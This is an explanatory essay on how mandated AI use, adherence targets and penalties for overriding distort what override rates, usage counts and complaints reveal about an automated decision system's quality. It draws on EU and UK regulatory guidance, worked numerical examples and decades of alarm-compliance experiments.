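# Mandated AI use and what override rates, usage data and complaints still reveal about quality

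## What override rates, usage counts and complaints are meant to show

Organisations that use an AI system to help make decisions need to know how often its recommendations are wrong. Checking them against the truth is slow, costly and, for some decisions, impossible. Managers, vendors and regulators therefore often rely instead on figures that day-to-day work already produces: how often staff overrule the system, how much they use it, and how many people complain about it. How well those figures reflect the system's quality depends on how free people are to overrule it, stop using it and complain. Some employers limit that freedom by requiring staff to use the system, rewarding them for using it or penalising them for departing from its recommendations.

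Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used a profiling algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, each with a different level of support, based on data such as age, education and work history. Clerks saw the category and had the authority to change it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that heavy workloads, too little training and a lack of clear guidelines on when to change a category made it hard for clerks to use that authority. It adds that managers in some offices discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

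The clerk in this example is the reviewer, the person who receives the system's recommendation and can accept or override it. An override is a person's recorded decision to reject or change the recommendation. A clerk who leaves the category alone but quietly finds the jobseeker extra help has disagreed with the algorithm without recording an override. The overseer is whoever judges the system from aggregate data, such as the head of the office, the ministry, the vendor, an auditor or a regulator. Overseers never meet the jobseeker. They have the override rate (r), which is the share of the system's recommendations that people override; usage counts, such as logins or the share of cases that staff run through the system; and complaints, including formal appeals, from staff or the people affected by the decisions.

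The overseer uses override rates, usage counts and complaints to infer quality. If clerks rarely change the category, it is presumably right most of the time. If the override rate climbs from one month to the next, something may have broken. If employees open a tool often, they presumably find it useful. If hardly anyone complains, the system presumably does little harm.

All of this assumes that people could easily have acted differently. The clerk who accepted the category could have changed it, the employee who opened the tool could have left it closed, and the jobseeker who kept quiet could have objected. If so, their behaviour is decent evidence of their opinions. Those opinions must also reflect quality. A clerk who has a few minutes per case and sees only the category on the screen is in no position to judge whether it is right, even if disagreement would be welcome.

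In a made-up quarter at a job centre, the algorithm categorises 1,000 jobseekers and gets 50 wrong. The clerks change 40 of the 50 wrong categorisations and 10 of the 950 correct ones.

- The error rate (e), the share of recommendations that are wrong, is 5%. The overseer wants this number and usually cannot see it.
- The catch rate (c), the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, is 80%.
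- The needless-override rate (w), the share of correct recommendations that reviewers override, is about 1%.
- The override rate is 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. That it equals the error rate here is a coincidence, since any override rate blends catches with needless overrides in proportions that depend on how often the system errs.

An override is appropriate if an independent expert judges that it was right. If the expert is reliable, 40 of the 50 overrides in this office were appropriate.

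### Forms of pressure

"Mandatory AI" can refer to several kinds of pressure from employers, which distort the figures in different ways. A usage mandate requires or rewards use of the system, whether or not people follow its advice. An adherence target requires or rewards decisions that match the advice. Two other arrangements let people disagree with the advice but make doing so more burdensome. The examples below are invented.

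| Form of pressure | Example in a job centre | Figure it distorts most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Usage mandate, as a rule | Clerks must open the profiling tool for every new jobseeker | Usage |
| Usage mandate, as a reward for use | Clerks who log the most sessions get a bonus | Usage |
| Adherence target | At least 98% of the office's decisions must match the algorithm's category | Override rate |
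| Required justification | Accepting a category takes one click; changing it takes a written statement of reasons | Override rate |
| Penalty for a wrong override | A clerk who changes a category that later proves correct gets a bad mark at appraisal | Override rate |

A clerk under a pure usage mandate must use the tool but is free to disagree with it. Her usage count is then almost no evidence of whether she finds the tool helpful, but her override rate may still be a fairly good measure of how often she disagrees. Under an adherence target, nearly the opposite is true. The Polish managers who banned changes had in effect set an adherence target of 100%, so an override rate of zero from their offices would have measured obedience.

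The effect of requiring justification is harder to judge. A clerk who must write down her reasons may think twice about a careless override, which is good, but she may also let a doubtful category stand at the end of a long day. A penalty for wrong overrides deters reviewers through fear, which they can feel even without a written rule. The EDPS observes that reviewers may hold back because the system's recommendation might later turn out to have been correct. In the same paper, it also warns organisations against making the human reviewer the scapegoat when an automated system fails. A reviewer who expects that treatment has some reason to override defensively, which would raise the override rate even if the system had not got worse.

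These pressures all fall on staff, whereas the jobseeker's constraint is that there may be no other job centre to go to.

### Two readings of a low override rate

Even without any pressure, reviewers may stop disagreeing because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it or to overlook what the system missed. In *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says people trust AI output regardless of its accuracy because they see models based on mathematics and data as objective. The EDPS adds that reviewers defer more readily when the system works on complex or specialised data that they feel unqualified to question.

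A low override rate can mean that the system is good or that the reviewers have stopped objecting to its mistakes. In a second imaginary job centre, again with 1,000 jobseekers, the algorithm gets 300 of them wrong. The clerks change 45 of those results and 5 correct ones, so they make 50 overrides, the same 5% rate as in the first office. The algorithm's error rate is six times as high, and the clerks catch 15% of the errors instead of 80%, but an overseer who compares the two offices by override rate will rank them equal.

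Automation bias and pressure also look the same in the log. A clerk with automation bias has no objection to record, while a clerk with an adherence target may have a valid objection but not record it. Dropping the target would bring the second clerk's objections back into the data, but it wouldn't help the first clerk, who needs more time, better information or practice at spotting the system's errors.

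### What European and UK bodies ask for

The EU's main rule, *Article 14* of the AI Act, concerns the ability to override. In the European Commission's consolidated text, it requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The people overseeing a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse the output". They must also be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, which is hard to reconcile with a strict usage mandate, though Article 14 does not mention mandates.

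A supplier can satisfy the design duties in Article 14 with a working override button. Whether people feel able to press it depends more on the organisation that deploys the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 sets no expected rate of agreement or override and does not treat either as evidence of anything, so an override rate of zero is compatible with it.

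These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July delayed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates, given in the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products already covered by EU safety law. In draft guidelines of May 2026, quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the Commission wrote that a system stays high-risk whether or not a person takes part in the decision.

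The EDPS paper has no legal force and offers no legal interpretation, but it goes further into what oversight requires in practice. Drawing on earlier research, the EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight: the reviewer needs a means of intervening, the information to evaluate the system's decisions, the agency to override them, and intentions that fit the role. Under nearly the same conditions, an overseer could take a low override rate as a sign that the system works well. The paper treats agreement with the system mainly as evidence about the reviewers. The EDPS tells auditors to examine how far reviewers rely uncritically on the output. Spanish police officers agreed with a domestic-violence risk tool 95% of the time, which the EDPS interprets as a possible sign of trust but also as a reason to doubt that the officers were exercising independent judgement. Where reviewers rely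 heavily on recommendations, the EDPS says the deployer should presume that the system is in effect deciding on its own.

In the UK, human involvement determines which legal rules apply to a decision. Under data protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An employer who can show that a manager was meaningfully involved avoids these duties, and so has a reason to want some overrides on record as evidence. A vendor who wants to advertise an accurate product would prefer as few overrides as possible.

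The ICO set out its view of "meaningful" in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) of 31 March 2026, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should assess the decision before it takes effect, have the discretion and authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the reviewer should do this for every decision about a person, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. The draft sets no threshold for agreement. The consultation ran until 29 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*. The guidance appears not to have been final by 13 November, when the ICO's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO also plans a statutory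 code of practice, which the finished guidance will inform, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

The ICO's older AI guidance is more explicit about agreement rates than the new draft. In the older guidance, the ICO calls analysis of why and how often reviewers accept or reject the AI's output a key part of risk monitoring. If monitoring reports show that reviewers routinely agree with the output, and the reviewers cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed it, their decisions may count as solely automated. Routine agreement is therefore evidence about human involvement, but it is not conclusive on its own. The ICO also wants reviewers to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding the output, and adds that policies and training cannot create that confidence without a supportive culture.

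An organisation's account of its checking can differ greatly from its practice, as the ICO found in its inquiries among employers that recruit with automated tools. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of these employers described their tools as decision support, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and picked the candidates, but the evidence pointed to solely automated decisions. In the ICO's worked case, the tool marks candidates red, amber or green, and the manager is trained to review every score. The manager studies the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections rubber-stamped and solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. An override rate for the whole pool would combine the greens, whom the manager really assessed, with the reds, whom the manager barely assessed and who have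 most to lose from a wrong score.

Surveys that ask organisations whether they check AI outputs are therefore not very reassuring. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites government research in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. Most of the recruiting employers would presumably also have said that they checked outputs.

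Under *Human review*, the ICO's audit toolkit says organisations should log each override with the reasons for it and give reviewers a manageable caseload. Requiring reasons only for overrides is a mild form of required justification, which the older guidance avoids by expecting reviewers to explain acceptances too. The toolkit also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to find out whether their input is meaningful. Similarly, a planted case has a known right answer and is put into the normal workflow to test reviewers.

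The ICO also notes in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) that if reviewers regularly change decisions when the people affected challenge them, the system may be performing badly and the organisation may need to fix it. Its older guidance similarly advises organisations to consider how to amend the system in this situation. A count of these changes covers only people who challenged a decision.

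## How compulsion changes what an override rate can reveal

An override rate adds together the errors that reviewers catch and the correct recommendations that they override needlessly. In terms of the error rate (e), the catch rate (c) and the needless-override rate (w), it is:

r = e·c + (1 − e)·w

In a hypothetical job centre, clerks change 60% of the algorithm's wrong categories and 5% of its correct ones. The algorithm categorises 2,000 jobseekers and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 5%. The clerks change 60 of those 100 categories and 95 of the 1,900 correct ones, so the override rate is 7.75%. The next year the local labour market shifts, and the algorithm gets 300 of another 2,000 jobseekers wrong, an error rate of 15%. The clerks change 180 of those 300 categories and 85 of the 1,700 correct ones, so the override rate rises to 13.25%.

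The error rate has tripled, but the override rate has gone up by only about 70%. Rearranging the formula shows why:

r = w + e·(c − w)

These clerks would override 5% of the algorithm's recommendations even if it were always right, and each extra percentage point of error adds c − w, here 0.55 of a point, to the override rate. If c equals w, the override rate stays the same however often the algorithm is wrong. This happens when clerks change categories at random or never change them. *Incentivizing Work to Be Reviewed* (2026), a theoretical paper on rewarding analysts whose reports are reviewed, has a similar result about agreement. If reviewers rubber-stamp every report, they agree with careful and careless analysts alike, so a bonus for agreement gives analysts no reason to be careful.

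High override rates should be read with the same caution. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean desirable oversight, and recommends reading such figures alongside qualitative case reviews. In the first year at the job centre, 95 of the 155 overrides were needless.

Epidemiologists have long used the same equation for a different purpose. They want to know how common a disease is, but their test misses some sick people and flags some healthy ones. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* writes the share of positive tests as a sum of true and false positives, exactly as above, with the disease in place of the error. Solving for the unknown gives what epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

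e = (r − w) / (c − w)

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the estimator fails when a test is as likely to flag a healthy person as a sick one, because the denominator is then zero. An overseer who knew c and w, perhaps from planted cases, could use it to estimate the error rate from the override rate. But a clerk, unlike a blood test, may become less sensitive under threat from a manager and override fewer of the AI's errors.

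### When a reviewer decides to override

A clerk rarely knows for certain that a category is wrong, but she may think it is wrong with some probability p. If she overrides it and is right, the gain is G, such as a jobseeker getting the right support. If she overrides it and is wrong, the loss is L. Overriding is worthwhile when p·G is greater than (1 − p)·L, which means p exceeds L/(G + L). If G is 4 and L is 1, she should override whenever she thinks the chance of an error is above 20%.

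If clerks also face a personal penalty F for overrides that turn out to be wrong, the threshold becomes (L + F)/(G + L + F), and a penalty of 15 raises it from 20% to 80%. A clerk who is 60% sure that a jobseeker is in the wrong category will then leave the category unchanged, even though she has noticed the likely error and ought to correct it, judging by the consequences for the jobseeker.

Required justification differs from a penalty because the clerk must write it whether or not she is right. If the effort of writing it is k, in the same units as G and L, the threshold is (L + k)/(G + L). With the same gain and loss as before, an effort of 3 also puts the threshold at 80%. At 4 or more, she will not override even if she is certain. A penalty for wrong overrides would not deter a clerk who is certain, provided she trusts whoever decides which overrides were wrong. An adherence target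 works more like required justification, because a well-founded override counts against it as much as a careless one.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, build this kind of threshold into a formal model. A decision-maker, such as a judge or a doctor, chooses between a safe and a risky action after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. She also has information that the algorithm lacks, for instance from talking to the defendant. She wants the same outcomes as the organisation, except that she suffers an extra loss if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. They prove that as this extra loss grows, she follows the recommendation as often or more often, and the organisation's results never improve and generally get worse. In some settings, the results are worse than if she had received no recommendation.

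In the model's simplest example, the human and the algorithm each see one of two independent scores between 0 and 1, and the risky action turns out badly if the scores add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends safety when its own score is above one half. Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The algorithm's safe recommendations are wrong 25% of the time, and a decision-maker who faces no extra penalty for overriding them overrides 25%. She catches 75% of the wrong ones and needlessly overrides about 8% of the correct ones. Now suppose that wrongly overriding a safe recommendation is three times as bad for her as an ordinary mistake. According to the model's formulas, her override rate halves to 12.5%, even though the safe recommendations are still wrong 25% of the time. She now catches 44% of the wrong ones and needlessly overrides 2% of the correct ones.

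Both rates fall because the decision-maker cannot apply a tougher standard only to needless overrides. If she could tell which overrides were needless, she would not make them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgements, separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from the amount of evidence she requires before acting. *Dynamic Integration of Reward and Stimulus Information in Perceptual Decision-Making* applies it to monkeys that receive a larger reward for one answer than for the other. The larger reward shifts their decision criterion, so they give that answer more often both when it is right and when it is wrong.

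McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this personal risk with a doctor who departs from an algorithmic standard and whose patient then comes to harm. She can expect closer scrutiny than a colleague who followed the standard. They also expect the risk to depend, in many workplaces, on the direction of the override. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice may face an outcry if that person commits a crime. If she jails someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe what that person would have done outside. Fear would then suppress overrides towards the risky option and leave overrides towards the safe one largely intact. An overall override rate hides this difference, so it makes sense to calculate a separate rate for each type of recommendation.

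*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes reviewer authority among its principles for designing oversight, meaning that overriding should not hurt a reviewer's career under a throughput metric. In the terms used here, F and k should be close to zero. Few employers could honestly promise exactly zero, because even a short explanation takes time.

### How much a penalty hides

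Suppose the job centre's management announces that clerks will get a bad mark at appraisal for every wrong override. Nine clerks in ten decide never to override again, and the rest carry on as before. The office's catch rate drops from 60% to 6% and its needless-override rate from 5% to 0.5%. When the error rate rises from 5% to 15%, the override rate now rises from 0.775% to 1.325%.

The override rate still rises by about 70%, so a manager who tracks percentage changes would see the same jump as before the penalty. But overrides are now rare. Among 1,000 jobseekers, the expected number rises from about 8 to about 13, and a difference of that size could easily be chance.

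The usual measure of this is the number of cases an overseer needs in each period, before and after the change, to detect it reliably. For a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size, the overseer needs about 480 cases per period if clerks override freely and about 5,400 under the penalty. An office that handles 1,000 jobseekers a quarter would collect 480 cases in about six weeks and 5,400 in about sixteen months.

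Both rates fall tenfold if most clerks give up and a few ignore the threat. If every clerk instead raises her threshold, needless overrides fall much faster than catches, as they did in the McLaughlin and Spiess example. Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of how much faster. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to score how well people check AI-assisted work. It measures ability as the distance between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate after converting both to a standard normal scale. For clerks with a catch rate c of 60% and a needless-override rate w of 5%, that distance is about 1.9. If it stays the same while fear pushes the catch rate down to 6%, the needless-override rate falls to about 0.03%.

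| Clerks' response to the penalty | Catch rate | Needless-override rate | Override rate at 5% error | Override rate at 15% error | Cases needed per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60% | 5% | 7.75% | 13.25% | about 480 |
| Nine in ten stop overriding | 6% | 0.5% | 0.775% | 1.325% | about 5,400 |
| Every clerk raises her threshold | 6% | 0.03% | 0.33% | 0.92% | about 2,700 |

In the last row the override rate nearly triples, so its relative change is close to that of the error rate. The few remaining overrides are also much more reliable. At a 5% error rate, about 92% of them catch a real error, compared with 39% in the other two rows. A single override therefore deserves more attention when the clerk knows she could be penalised for it than when she risks nothing. Jobseekers are still badly served, because 94% of the errors go through in both penalised offices.

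An overseer with enough data could therefore detect a change in the system even when the pressure to comply is quite severe, as long as that pressure stays constant. In practice, the pressure often changes when the system does, for example when an employer introduces an adherence target along with a new version of the software.

### When the override rate falls

In the job centre's bad year, there is no penalty, the error rate is 15% and there are 265 overrides among 2,000 jobseekers. The vendor installs an update, and the following year there are only 155 overrides, a fall in the override rate from 13.25% to 7.75%.

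The update may have worked. If the error rate fell to 5% and the clerks were as vigilant as before, they would make 155 overrides, and the errors they miss would fall from 120 to 40. But the update may also have achieved nothing. If the algorithm still gets 300 jobseekers wrong, and the clerks catch 70 of them instead of 180 while still changing 85 correct categories, the total is again 155. Their catch rate would then have fallen from 60% to 23%, and the errors they miss would have risen from 120 to 230.

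The overseer cannot find out which of these happened by collecting more data. Data on two million jobseekers would give her a very precise override rate, but one number cannot determine three unknowns. She needs outside information about c and w, or about e directly.

Outdated estimates of c and w can be worse than none. Suppose the overseer measured both carefully before any pressure and still uses 60% and 5%, but a mild penalty has since halved them to 30% and 2.5%. If the true error rate is 15%, the override rate is now about 6.6%, and the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an error rate of about 3%, which is wrong but plausible. The tenfold reduction would be less deceptive, because it lowers the override rate to 1.325%, from which the formula gives an obviously impossible negative error rate.

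### Pressure on effort

So far the clerk has studied each case as carefully as ever, and pressure has only made her less willing to act on her suspicions. Pressure can also lead her to spend less time looking, because she has little reason to open the file if she knows she will accept the category anyway. She then also becomes worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, and c − w shrinks more than it would from a higher threshold alone.

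Economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a general version of this problem in 1991. When a job consists of several tasks and the employer rewards only the one that is easy to measure, employees shift effort to it from the others, and the employer may do better with weaker rewards or none. A job centre can easily count how many sessions a clerk logs or how often she agrees with the algorithm, but it is much harder to measure how carefully she reads a file. A bonus for sessions can therefore reduce the catch rate even if she remains free to override. The popular summary is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

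Paying reviewers for correct final decisions becomes a less effective way to avoid this as the system gets better. If the algorithm is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who accepts everything without looking earns almost the whole bonus. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that incentives under accuracy-based payment schemes in general collapse as AI accuracy improves. Its remedy relies on auditing the reviewers' work.

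Even conscientious reviewers should adjust to how often the system errs. In the formula that Peh and colleagues use, the evidence a checker should demand before changing an output rises with the odds that the output is correct. The clerks in the 7.75% office should therefore become more suspicious if they learn that the error rate has tripled. With the same ability and the same view of how much each kind of mistake matters, they would catch about 81% of errors and needlessly override about 16% of correct categories. The override rate would rise to about 26%, rather than the 13.25% expected if their behaviour stayed the same. A sharp rise can therefore partly reflect news about the system, such as a widely shared story of one bad mistake, as well as its errors. The formula for r still holds, but c and w can change even when nobody applies any pressure.

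### Usage when people have no choice

Information systems researchers met the same problem with usage counts decades before AI mandates. They wanted to know which corporate computer systems were successful, and usage was easy to count, so they recorded inquiries, minutes of connection time, client records processed and what departments paid for computing.

DeLone and McLean (1992), in *Information Systems Success*, reviewed this literature and sorted its measures of success into six categories: system quality, information quality, use, user satisfaction, and effects on individuals and on the organisation. They found 27 empirical studies that measured success by use. They thought use was probably the most objective measure and the easiest to quantify, but "only pertinent when such use is voluntary". They credited this point to work from 1978 and 1980 that distinguished discretionary from "captive"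 users. They suggested measuring satisfaction instead when people had to use a system, but noted that people's general attitude to computers might bias their answers.

Seddon and Kiew, in *A Partial Test and Development of DeLone and McLean's Model*, argued that researchers who measured use were really trying to measure usefulness. Use is a good proxy for usefulness when people are free to choose and do use the system. When use is compulsory, hours of use are a poor measure of usefulness, but researchers can still ask users whether the system helps them do their job. Low use can also mislead, because people who don't use a good tool may have more urgent things to do. Seddon and Kiew therefore replaced use with usefulness and surveyed 104 users of a compulsory university accounting system. Perceived usefulness, system quality and information quality together explained 75% of the variation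 in satisfaction.

Seddon and Kiew also identified a weakness in usefulness as a measure: people consider a system more useful if its task matters to them, regardless of the system's quality. Payroll staff, for example, would presumably call even a very poor payroll program useful. Surveys also depend on candour, and an employee who is afraid to override the system may be equally reluctant to criticise it in their employer's questionnaire.

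In 2005, Iivari field-tested DeLone and McLean's original model, keeping use as a variable. *Task-Technology Fit and Person-Job Fit* (Suryani and Sumiyana, 2014) describes the setting as a mandatory accounting and finance system at the city council of Oulu in Finland. Users who thought better of the system and its information were more satisfied, and satisfied users reported a considerably larger benefit to their own work. How much they used the system had no significant effect on that benefit. Iivari's abstract contradicts itself on whether perceived system quality was linked to use, with one sentence ruling out a link and the next reporting one. A link would not be surprising, because a rule that staff must use a system seldom fixes how long they spend in it or how many of its functions they try.

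That remaining choice is one reason to treat compulsion as a matter of degree. *Assessing the Validity of IS Success Models* tested the DeLone and McLean model and Seddon's later revision of it on 274 users of a university's student information system, a setting it calls "quasi-voluntary". Both models fitted the data reasonably well. Where use was fully mandatory, some researchers have preferred to drop it as a measure of success, as Suryani and Sumiyana did in their study of a compulsory accounting system at Gadjah Mada University in Indonesia.

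When AI use is mandated, the informative part of the usage count is the part employees still control. If an employer demands 200 queries, staff reaching 200 is not evidence of the tool's quality. Queries beyond the quota, or repeated use of functions that aren't required, are closer to the voluntary use that DeLone and McLean had in mind.

### What a usage mandate can add

A usage mandate can arguably make override rates more informative, provided that people remain free to override. When use is voluntary, people who distrust a tool tend to stop opening it, so they have no recommendations to override, and the override rate describes only those who kept using it. A mandate adds the sceptics and their cases to the data, and those cases may be the ones the tool handles badly.

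Suppose a job centre has ten clerks with equal caseloads and a tool that is wrong 10% of the time. Six clerks choose to use the tool and are rather trusting of it. They catch 40% of its errors and needlessly override 1% of its correct recommendations, which gives an override rate of 4.9%. The other four avoid the tool until a mandate obliges them to use it. They then catch 80% of its errors and needlessly override 10% of its correct recommendations, which raises the rate for the whole office to 9.7%. Each extra percentage point in the tool's error rate now adds 0.51 points to the override rate, up from 0.39, so the override rate has become more sensitive to the tool's quality. The one risk is that an overseer will mistake the rise from 4.9% to 9.7% for a deterioration in the tool.

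This depends on the sceptics examining the recommendations. They might resent the mandate and override half of all recommendations, right or wrong. Or they might open the tool only because they have to and accept whatever it recommends. In either case their c equals their w, and they contribute nothing to the office's sensitivity, which falls to 0.23 of a point. With the same tool and error rate, the overall override rate would rise to about 23% if they were resentful and fall to about 3% if they were indifferent.

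The mandate also removes some information. Before it, the overseer could see that four clerks in ten were avoiding the tool and had reason to ask why. Their avoidance was weak evidence against the tool, since some may have had more urgent things to do, as Seddon and Kiew warn. An employer who plans a mandate can preserve much of this information by recording who used the tool beforehand and calculating separate override rates for those who did and those who did not.

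## Experiments on when people follow or reject automated advice

An override rate measures quality only if people overrule a system more when it is wrong more often. Psychologists have tested this in laboratories since the 1990s, mostly with alarms, because experimenters can set how many alarms are false. An alarm is a simple recommendation to act, and a person who ignores it overrides it.

In Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding task while alarms interrupted them. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, which psychologists call probability matching. For example, they answered roughly 75% of the alarms when 75% were true. The other students answered either all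 the alarms or none.

When people match, the share of alarms they ignore equals the share that are false, which an overseer would want, but they don't necessarily ignore the right ones. If a quarter of the alarms are false, a student who cannot tell which and ignores a quarter of them will ignore 25% of the false alarms (her catch rate) and 25% of the true ones (her needless-override rate). She handles 62.5% of the alarms correctly, when she could have managed 75% by answering every one. Her override rate still follows the error rate, but only because she has learned roughly how reliable the alarms are and adjusts both rates to suit, so it measures her general opinion of the system.

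*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reported four experiments with 256 participants, the first of which suggests that matching is partly an artifact of averaging. In that experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant. They did sums to order chemicals while an automatic inspector showed a green or red light for each container of finished product, about six a minute. They could send a container back for rework or let it pass, but could not check whether the light was correct. They gained two points for each right decision and lost two for each wrong one, and the points were converted into money. The students were in five groups, in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the red lights were correct. They learned how often the red lights were correct in a practice round with feedback, and the researchers then told them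 the exact figures.

By the second round, students acted on about 16% of alarms when only 10% were true, and on nearly all of them when 70% or 90% were true. At the lower levels, students on average seemed to match their response rate to the share of true alarms, but few individuals did. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, three answered nearly all of them, and 16 fell in between. This middle group tended to answer more alarms than matching would predict, responding to 20%, 47% and 66% when 10%, 30% and 50% were true. When most alarms were false, ignoring nearly all of them gave students the most correct decisions they could get without further information, and left more time for the sums.

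A team's override rate can be 50% because every reviewer rejects half the recommendations or because half the reviewers reject all of them. An overseer can tell which by calculating each reviewer's rate.

In all five groups, the inspector flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. Only the share of faulty containers differed. One alarm in ten was true when about 5% of containers were faulty, and nine in ten were true when about 82% were faulty. Two job centres with identical software could likewise have very different override rates because they serve different jobseekers. Each centre's rate would still reflect how often its recommendations were wrong, but an overseer would be mistaken to blame the software for the difference.

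### When people can check the advice

In the second experiment, 80 students could check the true state of a container before deciding. A check always gave the right answer but took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do their sums. Hardly anyone now ignored alarms outright. When only 10% of alarms were true, students checked almost all of them and made the right decision on 98%. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, students more often acted without checking, and the share of right decisions was lower, at 82% and 87% respectively.

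In these two experiments, very different reviewing produced similar override rates. When 10% of the alarms were true, students in the first experiment rejected about 84% of all alarms. Students in the second must have rejected around 90%, since they were seldom wrong. The second group rejected alarms it had found to be false, but the first group was guessing and presumably rejected most of the true alarms too.

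Making a check slower had little effect. In the third experiment, a check took about 14 seconds, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of alarms. The fourth experiment added another task, and Manzey and colleagues found that the extra workload affected how people responded. For a job centre, this suggests that a clerk's caseload may matter more than how many screens she has to open.

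People don't always check automated advice when they can, especially if the system is usually right. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on decision aids, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed tasks modelled on flying an airliner. Half had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their instruments never were. The aid made six recommendations that the instruments contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They therefore caught about 35% of the errors, even though no employer was telling them to follow the aid.

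The aid also failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students who had been watching the instruments unaided all along. Blind trust does not seem to explain this, since the students estimated that the aid's announcements and instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. Overall, they responded correctly to more events with the aid than without it, about 89 of 100 compared with 84.

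Together with the chemical plant findings, this suggests that people check less as a system improves. If so, they catch a smaller share of its errors as it makes fewer of them, and a falling override rate will make the improvement look bigger than it is.

### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of following an alarm system. Compliance means acting when the alarm goes off, and reliance means taking no action while it stays silent. He proposed that the two were independent. Many false alarms should make people less compliant, and missed problems should make them less reliant.

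The first chemical-plant experiment supports this. In the three groups whose green lights were right at least 86% of the time, every student relied on them, even though the share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 50%. In the group whose green lights were right only 41% of the time, two of the ten students treated almost every green light as an alarm.

*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found that the two are not fully separate. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while also watching a hard-to-read gauge. Some had no aid, some had a perfect alarm, some had an alarm prone to false alarms, and some had one that missed most failures. Students with the false-alarm-prone system steered worse than those with the perfect one, even before any alarm had sounded. They had apparently begun watching the gauge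 themselves, so false alarms had reduced their reliance as well as their compliance.

Their figures also make it possible to compare override rates for two kinds of error. One system sounded 72 alarms, of which 32 were false. The other stayed silent 72 times, and 32 of those silences were wrong. The error rate was 44% in both cases, but the responses differed:

| | False alarms | Missed failures |
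|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the alarms or silences | 44% | 44% |
| Share of wrong ones that students overrode | 65% | 95% |
| Share of correct ones that students overrode | 7% | 18% |
| Resulting override rate | 33% | 52% |

Each condition had only about eight students, so the exact numbers are imprecise. Still, an overseer who compared the two systems by override rate would think the second was wrong far more often.

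Outside the laboratory, the overseer would probably not see the 52%. Software can record that a doctor dismissed a warning, but it often records no override when she spots a danger it failed to flag, because there was no warning to dismiss. An override rate based on alerts therefore measures compliance, and it can look excellent even when the system misses most of what it should catch.

### Reputation and accountability

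People judge a system by what they have heard about it as well as by what they have seen. In a 1995 experiment, Bliss, Dunn and Fuller told participants that false alarms were rarer than they really were, and the participants responded to more of them. Similarly, a vendor could lower the override rate by announcing a more accurate version, even if the new version were no better. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), Bliss found that response rates also shifted modestly with how critical the alarm was and how hard the main task was.

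Accountability can make people more or less likely to check automated advice, depending on what they are accountable for. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students followed bad advice less often and missed fewer events that the system had not announced when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability for accuracy gives an employee a reason to look at the instruments, but an adherence target makes her accountable for agreeing with the system, so she risks getting into trouble if she looks and finds that it is wrong.

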